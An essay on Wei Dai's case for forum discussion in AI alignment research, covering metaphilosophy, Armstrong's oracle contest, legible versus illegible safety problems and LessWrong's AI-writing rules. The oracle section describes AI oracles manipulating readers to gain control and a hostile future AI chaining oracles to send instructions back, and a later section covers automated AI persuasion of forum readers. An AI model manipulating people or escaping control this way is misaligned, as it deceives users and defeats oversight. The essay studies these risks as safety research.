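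One reply was to build many different models of philosophical reasoning, check them against human reasoning and against each other, and act on conclusions that are acceptable under most of the models. Dai thought this was much riskier than understanding philosophy properly, because the models could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

Other commenters doubted that understanding philosophy in general could be easier than doing it. They argued that we would be sceptical of someone who couldn't understand mathematics and decided to work on metamathematics instead. One commenter noted that walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk, and so expected that philosophers would first have to solve many ordinary problems in decision theory and epistemology. Dai answered that humans can already "walk", since they do philosophy, though very slowly, and that an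 AI programmed with a good decision theory might solve a decision problem that its designers barely understand.

The robot objection seems stronger to me than this answer implies, because humans could walk for a very long time before they could program anything to do it. But Dai didn't expect success either. Dai described work on metaphilosophy as having a small chance of a large benefit, and thought a failed attempt would at least provide some evidence that the problem is hard. People might need such evidence before accepting a sacrifice as large as stopping technological progress.

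Dai has since put less weight on these explanations but still thinks it would be a big surprise if the same AI methods worked equally well for science and philosophy. The question remains central to Dai's work. In a 2026 podcast interview for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

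### The oracle contest

The contest that drew Dai into Stuart Armstrong's research was about oracles, AIs that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warned that most oracles would still have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating the people who read their answers.

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the motive. Suppose a random device hides the oracle's answer with probability ε, before anybody reads it. If the answer is hidden, people wait to see what happens and score the answer for accuracy. If they read it, the oracle gets a fixed score c whatever it wrote. Its expected score is

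ε × (expected accuracy when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − ε) × c.

Only the first term depends on the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing a reader. A low-bandwidth oracle is simpler and picks from a short list of possible answers, which leaves it little room for manipulation.

Both oracle designs make it hard to ask for anything useful. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions. The best question for each kind of oracle would win $350, and $300 was for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. People entered by posting comments, and anyone could comment on an entry. The contest closed at the end of August 2019, a month after Dai's essay appeared.

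*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* followed in June 2020. Dai won the counterfactual prize. Armstrong thought the best suggestions in this category had the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work, and that Dai's were the most useful of these. One entry of this type asked for the posts that would have ranked highest on the AI Alignment Forum at some future date, so that researchers could read them without waiting for anybody to write them.

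Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S, whose oracle would pick out the most promising criticism of a plan. Dai's oracle would pick where to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned, from a list of map coordinates and places such as "basement" or "browser history". The police would search there first and search more intrusively only if they found enough evidence. The oracle's reward would depend on the seriousness of the crime. Dai suggested this could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent threats to humanity's survival.

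cousin_it won $150 for the most important objection to counterfactual oracles. Such an oracle predicts what people would write if nobody read its answer. But the people in that prediction may be reading the answer of another oracle, which looks a week further ahead, and the people in the second prediction may be reading a third. A hostile AI built decades from now could use this chain to send instructions back to the present that help bring it into existence. The danger from the oracles therefore grows with the likelihood of such an AI.

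One commenter noted that this hostile AI would have to accept a loss in its own world, where nobody read the oracle's answer, for the sake of a world where somebody did. This amounts to paying in counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that Nesov had discussed ten years earlier. The thread also produced a partial fix, which is to stop using oracles for N days whenever a hidden answer comes from an oracle that looks N days ahead. This breaks the chain, and insurance could cover the lost business, but a hostile AI that arises within those N days could still get a message through.

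Dai also wondered whether it would ever make sense to use a counterfactual oracle to predict people's work, since ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct answers, seemed to do much the same job. By July 2020, someone on LessWrong had asked about the dangers of having a future GPT language model write an Alignment Forum post. That proposal is close to the forum-prediction entry, but without the counterfactual scoring.

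The contest supports Dai's claim that wanting to join a discussion makes people catch up on the research. Within weeks of starting to follow the topic, Dai wrote entries that the subject's leading researcher judged the best. The contest is weaker evidence about forums in general, because a prize and a deadline may have supplied much of the motivation.

### Legible and illegible problems

In November 2025 Dai published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while it remains unsolved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment without a solution.

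Dai argued that solving legible problems may do harm by bringing deployment forward. Suppose the legible problems will take five years to solve and the illegible ones eight. If leaders deploy as soon as the legible problems are solved, the illegible ones will still need three more years of work. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in three years, the illegible ones will need five more. Dai considered making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before deploying.

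Dai woke up with this argument rather than getting it directly from a thread. Dai had apparently been trying to work out why it felt bad to hear that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, despite having long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. Dai suspected that earlier discussions had touched on the same logic, especially the arguments over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

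As Dai restates it, Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that less legible problems often depend on more legible ones. Researchers who align today's models gain the knowledge and skills they will need for models that humans can't easily supervise. Dai asked in reply whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The most damaging reply is that leaders do not wait at all. A commenter pointed out that alignment problems remain unsolved and nobody is halting development. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Others expected companies under competitive pressure to deploy even a system with a known 20% chance of catastrophe.

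Dai replied that the argument still works if we replace "legible" problems with those that actually delay deployment, such as a model that helps terrorists on request. The warning then holds, but it covers much less safety work, because solving a problem can't speed up deployment if the problem wasn't delaying it. The change also weakens Dai's positive advice, because if leaders ignore problems they already understand, explaining another one to them is far less useful than solving it.

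Readers disagreed about whether the idea was new. Dai was dismayed that after two or three decades of serious discussion, nobody could cite an earlier statement of such a simple idea. One commenter then pointed to a 2023 talk in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris chose projects partly by asking what AI companies weren't already working on. On this reading, people mainly disagree about which problems leaders already understand and which will become obvious as AI improves.

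The thread led to another post. Many readers had asked for examples, which Dai had left out on the grounds that most people would dismiss a truly illegible problem as not real. Within days Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list that includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good and the need for AIs that are competent at philosophy.

A commenter on the original post had argued that most such problems could wait until there was a corrigible AI to help with them, much as Shah had in 2019. Dai objected that the people in control might have bad values or make moral mistakes. The commenter agreed that this was a real drawback and added that public pressure could turn right answers into wrong ones, but thought the problem might be easier to solve than Dai assumed.

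Dai felt some hopelessness about making everything on the list legible to the people who matter. Dai saw a possible source of hope in future AI advisers, which might understand the problems even if today's leaders don't. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and Dai thought hardly anyone was working on that.

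## Why other researchers disagreed or stayed away

The main objection in the comments on the 2019 essay was that a lot of research needs experiments, while UDT and Dai's arguments about AI risk did not. The commenter who raised it agreed that forum participation was the better strategy for alignment, which at the time seemed to lack ideas more than papers. But in many fields ideas are plentiful and nobody knows which ones matter. It helps most there when someone takes an idea and shows that it works, which often requires long solitary effort that won't fit into the time people spend on a comment or post.

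Dai agreed, and suggested only that such researchers comment a little more.

### Discussion or data

Someone else thought a forum might also be good at sorting ideas. If an idea survives attacks from critics with different assumptions, that may be better evidence of its quality than anything one person could produce alone. They compared alignment to software security, where a flaw that the designer can't see may be obvious to an outsider.

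The original critic answered that discussion helps people use the evidence they already have, but they can often get far better evidence by working to gather it. People on a forum could try to estimate a city's population by debate, but a census would make the debate unnecessary. They could also argue about how much faster a machine-learning system would learn with a certain assumption built in, when they could find out by building it in and training the system. The critic called the forum's method "armchair reasoning", without meaning it as an insult, and thought people still need theory to decide which ideas are worth testing.

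The critic then argued that a result is much stronger evidence if the researcher chose the hypothesis before running the experiment, because many hypotheses usually fit the same data. The reply was that the data are the same either way. If an experiment's code shows which hypothesis it tests, anyone can catch a researcher who switched hypotheses afterwards. If it doesn't, the results could support several hypotheses, including ones the researcher never mentioned.

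Some made-up numbers illustrate the critic's answer. Suppose there are 1,000 possible hypotheses, and any result will fit ten of them. One researcher in ten understands the subject well enough to pick the true hypothesis, and the others guess. If they all choose after seeing the result, the guessers pick from the ten that fit and are right a tenth of the time, so 19% of all the researchers are right. If they choose beforehand, only one guesser in a hundred picks a hypothesis that turns out to fit. Most of the researchers whose predictions succeed are then ones who understood the subject, and about 93% of the successful predictions come from the true hypothesis.

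On this account, a successful prediction is impressive largely because it shows how good the researcher's judgment already was. The other commenter noticed that the critic had earlier described experiments as basically settling a question, but now described them as adding the last bit of evidence. The critic replied that what a researcher already knows usually outweighs a single experiment, which outweighs what they can learn by just thinking. The other commenter brought up Einstein, who presumably had the same data as other physicists and found a simple hypothesis that explained it. The critic considered relativity an exception.

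One of the critic's examples seems to me to favour Dai. You bet on a series of coin tosses, winning $2 when you are right and losing $1 when you are wrong. You assume the coin has some fixed bias, but your opponent secretly controls each toss and makes you lose every time. Your records will soon convince you that the coin is fair, which makes each bet look worth 50 cents on average, so you never stop. The critic meant this as a warning against carefully weighing hypotheses when the right one may not be on the list. But more tosses won't help either. You need somebody to suggest that your opponent is cheating, and a forum is a good place to find such a person.

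It is less clear than it seemed in 2019 that alignment is still short of ideas. One supporter of Dai's essay thought that building systems to test ideas would be even better than commenting, but that many safety ideas were ahead of the technology. That is a weaker reason to comment instead of building now that researchers can study misalignment in frontier models directly. But more experiments haven't settled whether the field is short of ideas. In a 2023 comment on *Announcing Dialogues*, Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team noted that many people believed experiments on large models had greatly accelerated alignment research, but he thought it had kept the same pace or slowed down over the previous two or three years. He saw some progress in understanding what happens inside models, and many variations on RLHF that didn't help with the hard parts of the problem.

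### The record that threads leave

The critic also complained that forum discussions are often long and winding. Two researchers may end up agreeing, but the transcript isn't much use to later readers.

Dai replied that people can still rewrite a thread as a short, clear post or paper, and that whether they do this often enough is a separate question from whether more people should comment. Dai also doubted that traditional research does better, since most disagreements between researchers don't make for publishable papers and leave no public record.

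The critic answered that people could distill threads but in practice don't. A paper may not show how a disagreement ended, but if new evidence settled it, readers can usually find the answer to the underlying question. Disagreements that people resolve just by talking seemed rare, at least in computer science.

They aren't rare in the subjects Dai writes about, where there is often no new evidence, and a messy thread is better than nothing. But I don't think distillation is a separate problem. Dai recommended commenting for its benefits to the people who take part, while a summary mostly benefits people who weren't there. Researchers who follow Dai's advice for Dai's reasons will therefore tend to leave many threads and few summaries.

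Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, commented that they thought about this a lot and expected to make a serious effort within a year to encourage distillation and make it easier. Another commenter set a calendar reminder and later reported that little seemed to have happened. A member of the team answered that they had tried several interfaces for distilling comment threads and found them all too clunky. Turning discussions directly into posts mostly hadn't worked, and a larger step of synthesis was needed in between. Raemon agreed that the tools hadn't materialized but said the team had put a lot of work into distillation in other ways, including the annual review. The team was also publishing edited transcripts and building a tagging system that it hoped would become more like a wiki. The commenter who had set the reminder replied that a talk isn't a discussion, so transcribing one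 doesn't solve the original problem.

One member of the team did publish a summary of Christiano's *What failure looks like* and its comments. Another reader suggested that newcomers could do this work, since it is fairly straightforward and would build their skills and reputation. Experienced researchers could point out threads worth distilling and offer to comment on a draft. But it is hard to keep anyone in the job. In a separate discussion, someone proposed that researchers hire a secretary to write up their conversations. Another person replied that anyone who understood the subject well enough would probably soon be capable of more important work.

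Forums have still made alignment easier to learn. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, quotes Rohin Shah as writing in 2020 that the AI Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". His rating covers polished posts as well as comment threads, so it is a weak answer to the critic.

### Researchers who seldom comment

Earlier in 2019, Dai attended a retreat with many alignment researchers and found that the vast majority of them didn't post or comment on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or did so much less than Dai would have liked. Dai had no chance to ask them why, so *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* offers guesses. Criticism can feel too harsh, and a person may feel they have lost a debate if the other side gets more upvotes. Writing comments takes more effort than talking. Replies arrive slowly or stop without explanation.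 Dai later added that commenting can leave a public record of being wrong.

In the 2019 essay, Dai treats the fear of looking stupid as an incentive to learn, but evidently many people just don't comment. Dai recognized that any forum unpleasant enough to keep out bad work by thick-skinned people will also keep out some good work by sensitive ones.

Shah gave a different reason. He thought most of the forums' readers shared assumptions about AI safety that he didn't hold. He first called these "the MIRI viewpoint", then "viewpoint X" because the first label wasn't quite accurate. People with this viewpoint focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions. They want every idea to connect, step by step, to a full solution, and they prefer precision to methods that can tolerate errors. Shah found some of this reasonable in moderation. He disagreed most with the demand for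 precision and the focus on explicit utility functions.

Shah had some evidence that the audience leaned toward viewpoint X. He had written a series of posts on how AI could learn human values, and he meant the first two chapters partly to bring readers with viewpoint X around to the view he presented in the third. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than the second and most of the first. He also looked through about the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum and, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, classified all of them as viewpoint X. This is one person's classification of a small sample, and readers may have preferred the earlier chapters for other reasons. But another respondent went through the forum's list of members and also thought they represented viewpoint X much better than they represented the field.

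Shah expected that critical comments from people with this viewpoint probably wouldn't help him, but he would feel obliged to answer them. He already had colleagues who understood his views. Dai said it would be good to have an online place for conversations with such colleagues, so that other people could listen in. He encouraged Shah to keep posting even if nobody engaged usefully with his ideas, and Shah said he planned to.

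Shah also found comments slow. During an argument about ways to limit an AI's impact on the world, he and another researcher, TurnTrout, moved to private messages. He estimated that they reached the same level of understanding about five times faster than they would have by exchanging long comments, mainly because they could reply in real time. Privacy helped a little, since he could leave out justifications that only a wider audience would need. But he doubted that he would understand the conversation if he reread it two months later, and he posted a distillation of it afterwards. Some of the extra time that comments take therefore goes into making them intelligible to other people.

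Other respondents had the same trouble with time. One said that a quick remark full of mistakes is forgivable in conversation but reflects badly on its author in writing. Another thought readers judged posts against the best writers on the site rather than against informal research conversation, which made commenting hard and posting extremely hard. A third kept checking obsessively for replies, and often decided that the effort of commenting would be better spent on a textbook. Some respondents also defended writing. One found it easy to be convincing in conversation, even to oneself and even while confused, and much harder on the page.

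One researcher mostly didn't participate because karma scores affected their motivation, and they didn't want their taste in research to drift toward the LessWrong average. They thought the field needed more people trying to find their own way in alignment and fewer following what was popular on the site. They also said that the Alignment Forum's membership system and special badges created two classes of user, and that cash prizes might make people less willing to share ideas. Someone else complained that readers use votes to boo or cheer, so the scores are a poor guide to what is worth engaging with.

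These replies are strong evidence against the idea that most people find commenting easy. One respondent took them to show that people who like to sit alone and write out their thoughts were already on the forum, while those who don't were missing. Dai probably had some of this in mind when calling ease the benefit least likely to generalize. Practice may help people who write slowly, but it won't give Shah a different audience or lead people who distrust karma to trust it. The researchers at the retreat could also talk to each other instead of commenting.

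### What people tried

Dai had suggested letting people hold discussions in real time, then post them for readers to vote on as a unit, with the votes going equally to both participants. Dai also wanted to turn off downvotes on the Alignment Forum and show people how often others had read their posts.

LessWrong's 2023 dialogue feature resembles the first of these suggestions. A few invited people write in a shared document, where each can see what the others are typing and begin a reply before they finish. They can publish after three or four substantial exchanges and add more later. In *Announcing Dialogues*, Habryka explained that publication makes a long conversation worthwhile for some people who would get too little out of a private one. A matching service followed in November. *New LessWrong feature* cites a retreat organizer's remark that the most valuable part of an event is usually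 the small hallway conversations between talks.

Dialogues deal with the slow replies, and participants only have to explain themselves to each other. It's less clear that they work for readers. In the comments on *Announcing Dialogues*, one person argued that dialogues earn too little karma for the effort, especially between people with different beliefs, and are less pleasant to read than posts, though often better for reaching the truth. Someone else replied that their own dialogues had taken much less time than almost any of their posts. Another reader found most dialogues poor, except those that were more like interviews. People later used the feature less than one supporter had hoped. A published dialogue is also a transcript, so it needs distilling as much as a comment thread does.

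In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal that takes nearly the opposite approach. It is for work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine-learning conference. They acknowledged that forums avoid the gaps and delays of existing journals, but thought forums generally give up quality certification to do so. They also thought that trends and hype can draw attention away from work that deserves review. Dai had argued in 2017 that open discussion is a better filter than peer review.

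The journal plans to pay its reviewers and credit them by name. Reviewers will also write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining whom it is for, what it contributes and what its caveats are. MacKinlay and Riedel offer this as an alternative to publishing a raw transcript of the review discussion. Paid reviewers will therefore do the distilling that LessWrong couldn't automate.

By late summer 2026 the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors and an advisory board that included Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. It was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". UDT might qualify, but Dai's work on metaphilosophy would be harder to publish there. A commenter who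 asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy was told that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new journal. The same reply invited examples of philosophical papers the journal should accept, so the question was still open.

Paid review is apparently the closest anyone has come to Dai's proposal that institutions pay people to comment. It avoids some of the proposal's problems, because an editor assigns a specific task and can see whether the reviewer has done it. But reviewers aren't paid to wander between threads and pick up half-formed ideas, which was the part of commenting that Dai valued most.

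In the disincentives post, Dai also asked whether LessWrong was preparing for automated manipulation. Dai expected that people would soon be able to hire an AI to scan forums and write posts or replies that pushed readers' beliefs and values in a chosen direction. Even a crude version could make public discussion much worse.

In its appeal for 2026 funding, Lightcone reported that new content on LessWrong had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's AI rules. A moderator described a steady stream of new users who believed they had awakened something in a chatbot. Several months later, more of the submissions were plausible-looking machine-learning experiments, and the moderators sometimes disagreed about whether these were legitimate. One reader asked several chatbots where to publish such material, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

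LessWrong's rules on posts by AI agents come closest to addressing Dai's question. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) requires an agent to work with a human who puts substantial thought into the text and vouches for it, and the post must list an existing human account as its main author. An agent may post alone only if it has information that isn't widely known and a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

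In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* changed the site's rules for human authors, requiring them to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, including text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. Light editing and using AI for research are fine. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, even those from established users. The reasoning is that readers want to know what a person believes, and that an author asked to defend a sentence shouldn't have to admit that a model wrote it. One moderator worried more about AI text damaging the site's culture, and wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that people skimming wouldn't mistake them for the main text.

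The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked whether he would have to label several popular posts he had written with substantial AI help. He dictates a rough draft, has a model rewrite it in his style, and edits the result. The moderators thought the posts were fine, and all four he listed scored zero on the detector. That is a sensible outcome for Nanda, who stands behind what he publishes. But the detector would probably also miss an automated persuader whose operator took the same care over its prose and posted through a human account.
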